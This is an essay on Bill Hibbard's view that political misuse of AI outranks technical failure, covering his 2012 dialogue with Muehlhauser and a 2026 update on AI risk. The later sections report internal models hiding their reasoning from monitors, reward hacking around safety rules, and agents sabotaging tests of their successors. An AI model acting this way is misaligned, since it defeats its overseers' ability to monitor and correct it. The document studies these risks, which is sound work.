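*Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012) begins with six statements that Muehlhauser and Hibbard both accepted. They agreed that technology could prevent involuntary death and that people could enhance themselves by merging with it. They thought humanity was on a risky course because it was unlikely to stop developing dangerous technologies. They also agreed that AGI would probably arrive this century, that it would transform the world for better or worse, and that making it turn out well would take careful work. The draft of these statements called AGI a potential existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, and Hibbard asked for it to mention "other serious risks" too.

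Hibbard worried most about what he called "political risk", the danger that AI lets a small group dominate everyone else. He distinguished this from "technical risk", the danger that AI escapes all human control. He thought this distinction explained why Kurzweil, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and a 2009 panel of AI researchers were so calm. In his view, they had considered only technical risk, which they did not take seriously, and had overlooked the danger from people who keep control of AI.

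Hibbard supported his ranking with a comparison from finance. Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon had written that economic stability ultimately depended on being smart enough to work out how to achieve it. Hibbard replied that people largely know how already, by limiting borrowing and stopping banks from hiding their debts. Imposing the limits is politically hard, although the arithmetic behind them is easy. A bank that has borrowed $97 of every $100 it invests is insolvent once its investments lose more than 3 per cent of their value, while one that has borrowed $80 can survive a loss of up to 20 per cent.

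This shows that politics can block a known solution, but not that the technical problem of AI has one. In 2012, nobody could name an AI equivalent of a borrowing limit.

Hibbard's better argument was that Muehlhauser would need politics even for his own aims. Muehlhauser wanted to speed up research on AI safety and slow down research on AI's abilities. Doing that worldwide would take an intense political effort, and if someone did find a safe design, governments would still have to make everybody use it. Hibbard thought slowing AI down was impossible because businesses, investors, politicians, armies and medical researchers all had strong reasons to want the technology.

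Muehlhauser suggested winning over the few researchers doing the most promising work, and he mentioned the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience. Rotblat is not an encouraging example, since the project finished the bomb without him. Muehlhauser also suggested getting superintelligence treated as a weapon of mass destruction, though he admitted that this might start an arms race instead.

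### Would a machine that knows human values spare humanity?

Hibbard worried less about the technical problem because of an argument about extinction, which he built up over several messages:

1. A machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity is intelligent enough to learn what people value.
2. Nearly everyone thinks human extinction is about the worst thing that could happen.
3. Any reasonable way of combining people's values will therefore put extinction near the bottom.
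4. A machine that maximises the combined values will not exterminate people, even to get the atoms in their bodies.

The third step is fairly solid. Suppose 100 people score possible futures from 0 to 1. Ninety-five give extinction a 0, and five, who think life is mostly suffering, give it a 1. All 100 give 0.6 to a future much like the present. Extinction then averages 0.05, and the ordinary future averages 0.6. Extinction also loses a vote by 95 to 5, and it loses if futures are ranked only by the score of the least satisfied person.

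Hibbard wrote that the adequate solutions lie within a "convex hull", which in geometry is the smallest shape without dents that encloses a set of points. Any average of points in the shape is also in the shape. So if every defensible rule gives extinction a score between 0 and 0.05, any average of those rules will too, and engineers do not have to find the one correct rule.

Muehlhauser objected mainly to the fourth step. He agreed that a superintelligence could learn human values, but argued that "capability does not imply motivation". In his view, billions of possible goals would lead a superintelligence to wipe people out, since almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and very few goals amount to satisfying human values. He compared getting this right in the first superintelligence to making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant.

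Hibbard's own warnings depend on the same point as this objection. The corporate AI in his stories knows everyone's values in detail and uses that knowledge to raise profits, so he already accepted that a machine can understand people without caring about them. His fourth step holds only if engineers have solved the technical problem of making the machine care.

Muehlhauser illustrated the danger of simple goals with an all-powerful "Golem Genie" that will return in fifty years, demand a utility function and enforce it literally for ever. If asked to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest mind able to feel pleasure, each reliving a single moment. Hibbard answered that no reasonable person would value such a universe, and that nobody should try to write the function down. He thought machines should learn values the way translation programs learn language, because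 programs that learned from large amounts of real language had translated better than linguists' hand-written rules. Muehlhauser agreed that any written summary of human values would be inaccurate, but saw no reason to think the problem was smaller than he had said.

Muehlhauser also doubted that "learn human values and maximise their satisfaction" meant anything definite. He asked whether "human" includes a baby born without most of its brain, or a person copied into a computer, and whether "values" are the signals in the brain's reward system or what people would want after some kind of rational reflection. He thought people were confused about the ideas themselves, not just about how to word them precisely, and that philosophers had settled few such questions in 2,500 years.

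Hibbard accepted that there was no perfect answer, but he thought the question of extinction did not require one. People can agree that killing everybody is wrong without deciding whether a digital copy is a person. But a machine that takes its instructions literally may still exploit the borderline cases. If digital copies count as human, for example, it could kill every living person, keep the copies running and record no extinction.

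In June Muehlhauser questioned whether people consider extinction the worst outcome. Most think some fates are worse than death. The philosopher David Benatar argues in *Better Never to Have Been* that coming into existence is always a harm, and many people who care only about reducing suffering agree that a painless end would be better. Hibbard replied that people who want to die usually want a way out of illness, poverty or abuse, which a powerful AI could give them. He also thought natural selection does not produce creatures that generally want not to exist. But he did weaken his claims, changing "maximally negative" to "nearly maximal negative" and dropping "broad" from his claim that extinction would score badly over a broad range of methods.

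Neither man mentioned a difficulty that remains even if everyone gives extinction the lowest possible score. An agent that maximises expected value will risk a terrible outcome if the likely gain is large enough. Suppose people score the present at 0.8, a much better world at 0.9 and extinction at 0. A plan that leads to extinction with probability p and to the better world otherwise beats the present when

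(1 − p) × 0.9 > 0.8, which means p < 0.11.

The machine would accept up to a one-in-nine chance of killing everyone. If people scored the present at 0.999 and the better world at 1, it would accept only a one-in-a-thousand chance. So the design's safety depends on the exact scores as well as the ranking, and people are not good at scoring such things exactly.

Hibbard used the argument again in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*. He admitted he could not prove that his proposed agent would avoid all unintended behaviour, but concluded that none of its unintended actions would cause extinction. That conclusion is too strong, because the argument rules out only extinctions that the agent foresees and is unwilling to risk.

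Hibbard left unanswered Muehlhauser's question about whether "human values" meant only the drives that evolution gave people, or also the views they reach by thinking. He had dismissed Benatar's view partly by appealing to evolution. But he also thought that people strongly tend to treat others differently according to their group, and he called this the most difficult issue. Some groups want to subjugate or exterminate others, and he suggested "semantic surgery" to remove such wishes from the values given to the machine. This part of the technical problem is political, because someone would have to decide which values to remove and could remove their opponents' values as well.

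Muehlhauser's last objection was that a machine could ruin humanity without wiping it out. His example was *With Folded Hands*, a 1947 story by Jack Williamson about robots built "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They take over everything that might be dangerous and operate on the brains of people who object. Hibbard pointed out that humanity does not die out in the story, and that the robots' instruction was not a serious attempt to combine human values. Muehlhauser replied with other futures people would hate, including one in which they have everything they want except novelty.

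Leaving one value out of a machine's utility function can do a lot of damage. Suppose people need ten things and the function covers nine of them. The machine will rank a future that supplies 91 per cent of the nine and none of the tenth above one that supplies 90 per cent of all ten.

Hibbard conceded that a powerful, literal-minded machine with a badly specified utility function would be a serious risk. He thought the open question was how narrow the target for avoiding extinction was, and neither he nor Muehlhauser could answer it. When Muehlhauser asked in April why he was less worried, Hibbard had said that he had no proof of a solution and that they had "different intuitions".

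### Can the public be taught?

Muehlhauser conceded more about the political problem than Hibbard did about the technical one. He called the political problem "a Very Hard Problem" and was not sure which of the two was harder. By the end of the dialogue he said he was very worried about AI designed to serve only a narrow group, and just as worried about well-meaning builders who did not take unintended consequences seriously. This was a considerable change for the institute, since Yudkowsky had told Hibbard nine years earlier that there was nothing to fight over.

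Muehlhauser was less hopeful about Hibbard's remedy of public education and a mass movement. He hoped the Singularity Summits helped a little, but doubted that "the masses" could make wise decisions with such complex information, and he saw history as evidence that they could not. He added that well-educated experts might do just as badly.

Hibbard agreed that this was frustrating, but he pointed to the environmental, consumer safety, civil rights and arms control movements, which had all achieved some success. He thought a movement about AI could start from things people already cared about, such as privacy and the loss of jobs to machines. He also wanted more AI experts to talk about political risk on television, and he admitted that his own letters and articles had not reached many people.

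These movements are good evidence that voters do not need to understand a technology in detail. Protests about radioactive fallout helped bring about the 1963 treaty that ended American, British and Soviet nuclear tests in the atmosphere, though very few of the protesters knew how to design a bomb. But the three countries went on testing underground, and the world's stock of warheads roughly doubled over the next two decades. The public had much less influence on the parts of the arms race that were not harming it at the time.

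The civil rights movement is a less helpful precedent for Hibbard. The Montgomery bus boycott of 1955–56 put pressure on the bus company because most of its passengers were black. Hibbard expected AI to take away this kind of bargaining power, so the movement he wanted would have to succeed before machines replaced most workers.

He also expected regulation to get harder as AI improved. In a March 2015 interview with Muehlhauser, he compared two American banking laws. The Glass–Steagall Act of 1933 had 37 pages, and the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 had 848, partly because lawyers for the companies it affected had helped draft it. Hibbard predicted that the AI systems being regulated would help the lawyers write the next such law. He thought the best counterweight was a public that understood the issue and defended its own interests, as it had with car safety. But he thought people would want close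 relationships with AI and would not accept a ban on them. At a conference that January, a lawyer had told him that whether a new information technology is legal depends on whether it is popular.

### The institute's prize

Hibbard's relations with the institute had changed greatly since 2003. MIRI's *Four Articles Added to Research Page* (2013) credits the dialogue with partly inspiring two papers Hibbard presented at the AGI conference in Oxford in December 2012. One of them, *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, won the institute's $1,000 Turing Prize for the best paper on safe designs or goals for AGI. In its closing discussion, Hibbard wrote that he thought the use of AI as a tool of military and economic competition was a greater danger than the unintended behaviors the paper addressed.

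Hibbard told his university's news service that he was not trying to create AI himself, and that IBM, Google or the Pentagon's research agency would do so. Hobson (2012), in *Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize*, quotes him comparing his work to the study of climate change, because both deal with the unintended consequences of things people want.

The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) named Hibbard as one of four new research associates. It also announced that Singularity University had taken over the Singularity Summit and that the institute would shift from movement-building to research. In April Hibbard had asked Muehlhauser to have the institute address political risks as well as technical ones, and in 2015 he still thought the summits were the best thing it had done.

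Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) published *Exploratory Engineering in AI* in the September 2014 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, which MIRI called the most widely read peer-reviewed publication in computer science (*New paper*, 2014). They argued that researchers can find dangers in whole classes of future machines by studying their mathematical structure, much as early rocket scientists studied spaceflight before anyone could build a spacecraft. They began with Knight Capital, a trading firm whose automated programs lost $440 million on 1 August 2012, to show that AI can do great harm even when people regard it as a mere tool. The article covers Hibbard's work on self-deluding agents but does not discuss who will own the machines.

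Two months later, Hibbard still thought the greatest risks were political, and wrote in his book that engineers would solve the technical problems. He told Muehlhauser in 2015 that he had held this view since his first paper in 2001, though he admitted that the book's technical chapters had little connection with the one on politics. At the January conference he had heard plenty of concern about technical risks and unemployment, but not much about the owners of AI manipulating society. He repeated the ranking on his website in May 2016. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) wrote that the prize paper had enjoyed a moment of glory and "has since been largely forgotten".

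### The ranking in 2026

The risks of human misuse and of machines acting on their own are connected, as a simple model shows, but people still often treat them as rivals. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, identifies eight speakers who argued that the danger is human misuse, not machines acting on their own.

Let p be the chance that the owners of the first superintelligence can control it, and let q be the chance that owners who can control it will use it to dominate everyone else. The chance of a technical disaster is 1 − p, and the chance of a political one is p × q. The political risk is larger when

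p × q > 1 − p, which means p > 1 / (1 + q).

If q is 0.4, p has to be above about 0.71 for a political disaster to be more likely than a technical one. Hibbard expected engineers to succeed, so his p was high and he ranked the political problem as harder. Muehlhauser's p was clearly much lower. If p is 0.5, the chances of a technical disaster, a political disaster and a good outcome are 50, 20 and 30 per cent. If better engineering raises p to 0.9, they become 10, 36 and 54 per cent. A good outcome becomes much more likely, but so does domination, because a would-be dictator needs a machine that obeys.

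Companies in 2026 do not seem close to a p of 0.9. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give the people monitoring them a false account of it. Mills partly blames reinforcement learning, because models learn to get around safety rules when cheating earns a higher score. Muehlhauser had warned Hibbard in 2012 that nobody could build a friendly AI out of a machine that only seeks rewards.

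Mills's sources are anonymous, so outsiders cannot judge how serious these failures are. Today's models have a good idea of what people value, as the first step of Hibbard's argument requires, but their developers still cannot rely on them to act on it.

The reasons for carrying on regardless are mostly political in Hibbard's sense. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic blamed commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He said researchers could only "nudge" AI towards better behaviour. A company that refuses a customer may lose the business. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude in a dispute over safety limits and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

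Companies sometimes put safety ahead of competition. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model over safety concerns. But that same month Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its report. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* reported that Anthropic had warned in June that, without global coordination, companies and governments would have to make difficult safety decisions under competitive and geopolitical pressure. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding regulation. Hibbard made much the same point to Muehlhauser in 2012, saying that safety researchers would need politics to achieve their goals.

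In the model, a race lowers p, the chance of avoiding a technical disaster. If p falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the chance of a technical disaster triples to 30 per cent, and the chance of a good outcome falls below 50 per cent.

Attempts to reduce the technical risk can also increase the political one. Mills reports that people at both companies have discussed keeping their best future models for internal use. Anthropic already does this with at least one model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) describes "Model 2", which the company uses heavily for programming and generating data and has no plans to release. If the gap between internal and public models keeps growing, a few companies will have much more capable models than everyone else, as Hibbard feared.

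Keeping a model inside a company does not make it safe either. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a "misalignment cycle", in which AI agents with bad goals help develop their own successors. They could sabotage the tests that would reveal a successor's bad goals, and each generation would be more capable than the last. Outsiders would find this hard to notice because the company would not have released the models.

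*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power is not a catastrophe in itself, and that anyone who predicts it will lead to one has to explain why society could not correct the problem. Hibbard's explanation was that the owners of superintelligent machines would have robot soldiers and machines that could persuade anyone. In his 2014 book he wrote that people can correct bad political decisions but probably not a bad decision in the development of AI. By that reasoning, a machine built to serve a few people would be as hard to undo as one that had escaped control.

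Some researchers now consider the two dangers similarly important. Davidson and colleagues call a seizure of power by a small group "comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected". The two scenarios are almost the same, except that in one the machine takes power for itself and in the other it takes power for the people who control it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, in a passage that *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces, lists both among the most catastrophic outcomes and includes Anthropic itself among the groups that might seize power.

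Some of the same precautions would help with both the political and the technical problem. An inspector who searches a model for hidden goals might find a goal of escaping, or a secret loyalty to the chief executive that someone has trained into it. The inspection would be little use against a secret loyalty of that kind if the inspector worked for the chief executive.

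## How common was Hibbard's concern in the early AGI community, and who took it up?

Other people in the early AGI community worried about which humans would control superintelligence, but few made it their main subject. Hibbard's political writing had little visible effect on research or funding. His best-known critic quoted his design for machine values, and other researchers built on his mathematics. Concern about concentrated power spread after 2014, mostly among people who could have come to it without him.

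Hibbard's website, which has dated essays and emails going back to 2001, proves that he voiced the concern. It is poor evidence that many people shared it, because one persistent writer can fill a website whether or not others agree. Counting what other people wrote is a better test of how common the concern was. Evidence that it influenced researchers or donors would have to come from later work that used his, or from money that somebody spent because of it.

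### Who else voiced it

Hibbard had several outlets beyond the mailing lists and the AGI conferences. The *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, a peer-reviewed journal from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a transhumanist think tank, published his article on the social contract in 2008 and another of his articles in 2010. A television interview with him and two other guests won an Emmy in 2009.

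Others had raised the concern before Hibbard's first column. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy's 2015 survey of the field, credits the physicist Mark Gubrud with introducing the term "AGI" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. The survey also cites that paper on the danger that AGI could help someone plan a military operation or a political takeover. The roboticist Hans Moravec had also recommended laws requiring AGIs to contain programming that made them safe and obedient, so Hibbard was not the first to want the law to dictate a machine's values. In 2003 Bostrom warned that the creators of a superintelligence might build it to serve only a select group.

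The sociologist James Hughes, who ran the think tank behind the journal, came closest to Hibbard's whole position. In *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* (2007), a talk at the Singularity Institute's summit, he warned that AI could magnify the "malicious and stupid intents" of the people who controlled it. He wanted people to need a licence to use dangerous AI, as they do to drive, and he wanted the most powerful systems to be under democratic control, as nuclear weapons are. He also wanted everyone to receive a share of what robots produced.

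Hughes was the kind of speaker Hibbard had found missing from the first summit, and in April 2007 Hibbard had recommended two of Hughes's writings on his website. The institute evidently let its audience hear this view. But Hughes began by saying he had just heard that some people there hated politics and public policy.

In *The Artilect War*, the computer scientist Hugo de Garis (2001) expected a war over whether to build superintelligence at all. "Cosmists" would want to build godlike machines, or "artilects", and "Terrans" would want to stop them for fear that the machines would exterminate humanity. He thought only a mass political movement could stop the machines' progress, because commercial demand and rivalry between the United States and China would drive it.

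In his 2012 article *Will corporations prevent the Singularity?*, Goertzel worried that companies would hold superintelligence back because they exist to make money for shareholders, and a singularity might make money worthless. Hibbard replied that March with the essay *The Singularity Will Not Eliminate Money*.

A reader of the 2012 dialogue between Muehlhauser and Hibbard put the concern most bluntly, saying that a "1% machine", one that serves the most powerful 1% of humanity, was a lot more likely than a technical accident that destroys civilisation.

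These people often worried about different things. De Garis feared a machine that nobody controls and the people who would fight over building it, which is a different fear from Hibbard's. Goertzel thought companies might obstruct the singularity, while Hibbard thought they would own it. Even Hughes spent much of his talk on software that escapes control. His main example was the Storm Worm, a malicious program that had taken over as many as two million computers and attacked researchers who tried to study it.

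### How many people made it their subject?

The first AGI conference, held in Memphis in March 2008, included a workshop on the social and ethical implications of AGI. According to AGI-08 (2008), the organisers added it because earlier futuristic discussions had not always taken full account of the science. If concern about who controls AI was common among AGI researchers, it should have been common there, though this is a small test.

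The AGI-08 list of accepted papers has nine for the workshop. Going by their titles and abstracts, only Hibbard's *Open Source AI* was mainly about which people would control the technology. De Garis wrote about the war he predicted. Two papers discussed how machines might acquire ethics, and another covered a software framework called OpenCog. The rest were about designing the future, the implications of reinforcement learning, the behaviour of advanced AI, and consciousness. Hibbard's paper is one of 49 in the printed proceedings, which leave out one of the nine workshop papers, according to dblp's *AGI 2008* (2008).

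A more generous count would include de Garis, because his war is a struggle between groups of people, and OpenCog, because anyone could use its code. That makes three out of nine. Nine papers are too few to settle much in any case. Suppose a third of all the people who might have written for the workshop would have chosen Hibbard's subject. The chance that nine of them, picked at random, would produce no more than one such paper is

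(2/3)^9 + 9 × (1/3) × (2/3)^8 ≈ 0.14,

or about one in seven. The count is good evidence that the subject did not dominate, but weak evidence that it was rare.

Whether any talks at the next year's workshop addressed Hibbard's concern depends on how broadly it is defined. AGI-09's *Conference Schedule* (2009) lists four talks. None has the control of AI by a small group as its stated subject, but two come close. James Albus, a robotics engineer who had argued since the 1970s that every citizen should own a share of automated industry, asked how people would get an income if AGI did all the jobs. Goertzel asked whether "sousveillance", in which ordinary people watch the authorities as well as being watched by them, was the best path to a safe singularity. The workshop's organisers turned down Hibbard's *Temptation*, but they can hardly have objected to social questions as such.

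In 2005 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a symposium on machine ethics. The contents listed in AAAI (2005) include papers on Asimov's laws, on a household robot that follows utilitarian ethics, and on the moral status of robots. These papers are about how a machine should behave, with little on who will own it. Hibbard (2005), in *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, complained that the collection had no serious discussion of practical problems such as nearly total unemployment. One paper mentioned Bill Joy's warnings, but only to rebut them.

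Hibbard had a personal grievance, since the symposium had rejected his essay *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* and offered him a poster instead. But he also knew of at least one other rejected paper on these problems, by a well-known writer on AI ethics. The number of published papers therefore depends on what organisers accepted as well as what people cared about, and probably understates how common the concern was.

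The rejection does not prove hostility to his politics either. One reviewer, whose comments survive in Hibbard's *Comments 1 rebuttal*, wrote that Hibbard had tried to summarise too much in too little space and had made "too many false or questionable statements". Hibbard answered that the reviewer had given no example of an error in the background sections. He was entitled to one, but the criticism of the essay's scope is fair, because the essay covers neuroscience, Hobbes, Rawls, Marx, the singularity and a political programme in a few pages.

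The 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited, has one chapter on AI, by Yudkowsky, mainly about machines that do what nobody intended. In a separate chapter, the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether new technology could help a totalitarian government last forever. The editors clearly took tyranny seriously but did not treat it as the main problem of AI.

Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey gives the broadest view of the field, with more than 300 references. They acknowledge that AGI might give "overwhelming military, economic, or political power" to the groups that control it, and they cite five works on this and related points. They then say that they focus on AGIs that behave in unexpected and harmful ways even when their owners mean well. This treatment is typical of the literature before 2015, in which specialists knew about the danger and could cite sources for it, but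 most then turned to another problem.

### What people used his work for

Most readers probably first met Hibbard's name in Yudkowsky's chapter, which mentions him as an example of technical failure. In an email of 6 June 2006, posted on Hibbard's website, Yudkowsky explained that many AI researchers had made similar mistakes, but mostly in conversation or quick emails. His editors wanted him to quote specific people. He had read the online version of Hibbard's book, and then searched Hibbard's articles for the same ideas so that he could cite a journal.

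Hibbard therefore became the example largely because he had published. Yudkowsky called the source a peer-reviewed AI journal, though it was a column in a computer graphics newsletter. He also knew that Hibbard considered the main issue political, but that part of the column was not relevant to a chapter about how machines go wrong. Two years later, in his post *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky used Hibbard again, this time to illustrate his point that nobody needs a professional certificate to talk about the morality of AI.

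Sotala and Yampolskiy treated him more kindly. They list eight of his works, half of them from 2012, when he was publishing mostly technical papers. On regulation they cite only the 2005 essay, and say that he calls for international rules to make AGIs value human well-being but "does not go into much detail". That is accurate about the essay but unfair to Hibbard, whose emails of May 2003 had specified a speed limit, exemptions, inspections, chip controls and informers. They credit possibly the most detailed proposal to Wilson, who recommended a treaty under which experts would decide when research had become dangerous enough to regulate or suspend.

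Hibbard's most specific proposal was overlooked because he made it in an email. Yudkowsky had deliberately not quoted emails, and scholars who survey a field seldom search old mailing lists. They instead found the essay that the 2005 symposium had turned down.

The survey also shows that regulation had become more respectable. MIRI's founder had thought in 2001 that no law could help, but Sotala, who worked with MIRI, and Yampolskiy were "generally supportive of regulation" and listed it among the most promising approaches for the medium term. They mainly wanted to prevent an arms race between developers. This argument overlaps with Hibbard's but does not depend on it. They also discussed regulatory ideas from the American judge Richard Posner, Hughes and several others.

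Another paper from the same 2008 workshop had a very different reception. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that an AI with harmless goals can still behave harmfully unless its designers are careful. Sotala and Yampolskiy use this argument at two points in their case that AGI is dangerous, but they mention Hibbard's *Open Source AI* in only one sentence. Muehlhauser cited Omohundro's argument against Hibbard in 2012.

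Other researchers took up Hibbard's mathematics. Everitt and Hutter discussed his utility functions in their work on self-deluding agents, and in 2021 the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published a paper on variations of "Hibbard's intelligence measure". Samuel Alexander wrote it and, according to Hibbard, generously invited him to be a co-author. No one took up his political ideas as clearly, although Goertzel and three others joined him in the 2016 petition for transparent AI.

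Hibbard's attempts to reach the public had mixed results. His website lists ten letters that the *New York Times* printed between 2004 and 2017, half of them with machines or robots in their titles. Letters can carry a warning, but they leave little room for an argument about wealth, intelligence and the social contract. He also lists six opinion articles that he offered to the paper between 2004 and 2023, but he lists none of them as printed.

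The paper printed nine of the ten letters he lists up to 2014, but only one of the six after that. He may have begun listing more of his unpublished letters, but he did not become more successful as AI became front-page news. In 2012, when the paper was still printing most of his letters, he had already told Muehlhauser that he had "not been very effective in reaching the broader culture".

### Why his politics did not spread

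Belief in a hard takeoff explains much of the institute's lack of interest. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues describe the institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion", another name for the singularity. Hibbard admitted in the 2005 essay that if it came very fast, there might not be time to regulate before the people who controlled the machines also controlled the world.

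The people who shared some of Hibbard's concern generally expected a slower change. De Garis imagined household robots that became a little more intelligent with each new model, and Hughes mocked the idea that AIs would "bootstrap themselves into godhood in 3.5 seconds". Goertzel expected a pace between gradual change and a hard takeoff. This pattern is consistent with takeoff speed explaining who shared the concern, but a hard takeoff is a reason to doubt only Hibbard's remedy, not his concern. As his own sentence shows, a fast change would make the owners of the first machine more dangerous, provided they could control it. The institute doubted that they could, and that doubt, more than the speed of takeoff, made his worry seem irrelevant.

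Some people accepted that a few owners might control superintelligence but thought it mattered little. Another reader of the 2012 dialogue argued that an AI built for an exclusive club "wouldn't be that bad". If it spent 0.001 per cent of its resources on things that everyone else cares about, the outcome would be worse than with a machine that serves everyone by a factor of 100,000. The reader called this negligible next to the difference between a friendly AI and an unfriendly one. If the galaxy's roughly 100 billion stars were divided this way, everyone outside the club would still have a million stars between them.

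The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the club gives something away, and it gives no value to freedom. People who live on an owner's charity can lose it whenever the owner changes his mind. The same reader thought such a machine unlikely, because people would refuse to fund or work on an AI project that treated them unfairly. Someone replied that this argument fails if "AI project" is replaced with "company".

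The reader who feared a 1% machine had also noticed this way of thinking, and connected it with "maxipok", Bostrom's rule of trying to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome. The reader suggested that, under this rule, some people would accept a future that serves only 1% of humanity because it would still serve someone. But Bostrom's own 2002 list of threats to humanity's future included a repressive world government that never ends.

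People's interests also mattered. Programmers and mathematicians founded the field, and many preferred problems they could work on themselves, such as proving theorems, to building a political movement, which needs millions of people. In April 2012 Muehlhauser told Hibbard that his biggest problem was a shortage of good technical AGI safety researchers, and asked how to attract more. Hibbard's answer was mostly about mathematics. He thought that the theory of AGI had grown quickly since 2005, when Hutter published a book about AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal learning agent. He also thought that the AGI conferences and their journal now gave young researchers respectable places to publish.

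Hibbard's own career followed the same incentives. All seven papers he gave at the main AGI conferences between 2008 and 2014 were technical, on subjects such as measuring intelligence and preventing self-delusion in machines. He presented his political work, including the 2011 talk on the end of roughly equal intelligence, at the attached workshops, so someone who read only the main proceedings would have missed it. The institute's prize was for safe designs and goals, so his arguments about ownership could not have won it.

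His flawed design for machine values must also have hurt him. In 2003 he had asked for a law requiring every superintelligence to use it, and people who thought the design would kill everyone had no reason to study his plans for inspectors. But the worry about owners does not depend on any design, and his politics did not catch on even after he admitted the error in September 2012 and won the institute's prize that December. The article he and Muehlhauser published in 2014 did not discuss ownership. The flawed design can therefore explain some of the early resistance, but not the lack of interest after he admitted the error.

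Hibbard also had no organisation. He had a web page and an office at a weather centre, while the Singularity Institute had staff, donors, conferences and a newsletter. Hughes did run an organisation, with its own journal and a stated aim of bringing transhumanists in from "the futurist fringes" to influence public policy, but it did not turn the democratic control of AI into a research field either.

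That leaves timing, which is probably the best explanation. A few technical researchers could start work on AGI safety while almost everyone else ignored them, but Hibbard's plan needed public support. Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote in 2014 that mainstream academics did not consider AGI a serious threat, which made regulation unlikely in the near future. They also cite a suggestion by Goertzel and a co-author that governments might not act until an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that shows everyone AGI is possible. The Soviet satellite Sputnik shocked the United States in 1957 and led to the creation of NASA within a year. In 2005 Hibbard could point only to chess programs, trading software and an army project that was years from working.

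Timing is only part of the explanation. When donors became interested, they funded some political work, but gave the money to established academics. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, announced about $7 million in grants to 37 teams, mostly with money from Elon Musk. Most of the projects were technical, but the largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a centre on AI strategy and policy. Hibbard was by then a retired programmer of 67 who had published his book online himself, and an organisation would have helped him get funding.

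### The same worry from other people

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a far wider audience than anything Hibbard wrote. It includes a "common good principle", which holds that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. This is very close to what Hibbard had wanted since 2001. But Bostrom had written about machines that serve a select group as early as 2003, so the resemblance is not evidence that he took the idea from Hibbard.

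By October 2017, the *New York Times* columnist Maureen Dowd and Steve Bannon, who had just left his job as President Trump's chief strategist, had both talked about the danger of AI in the hands of elites, though they agreed about very little else. Hibbard called this "good news indeed". He also recommended the work of Shoshana Zuboff, whose 2019 book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* describes how companies such as Google and Facebook profit from predicting and influencing what people do. Hibbard had warned about much of this in 2008, but Zuboff reached her conclusions by studying the companies' business, without a theory of superintelligence.

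Something similar is true of the writing on AI and concentrated power from 2025 and 2026. Davidson and colleagues reason from the history of coups and from how companies now train and control their models, neither of which requires knowledge of the SL4 mailing list. It is unclear whether the main authors in this field have read Hibbard. He wrote down several of their arguments two decades earlier, but that doesn't show that he influenced them. Showing influence would require a citation, an acknowledgement or a reader who remembers changing their mind because of him.
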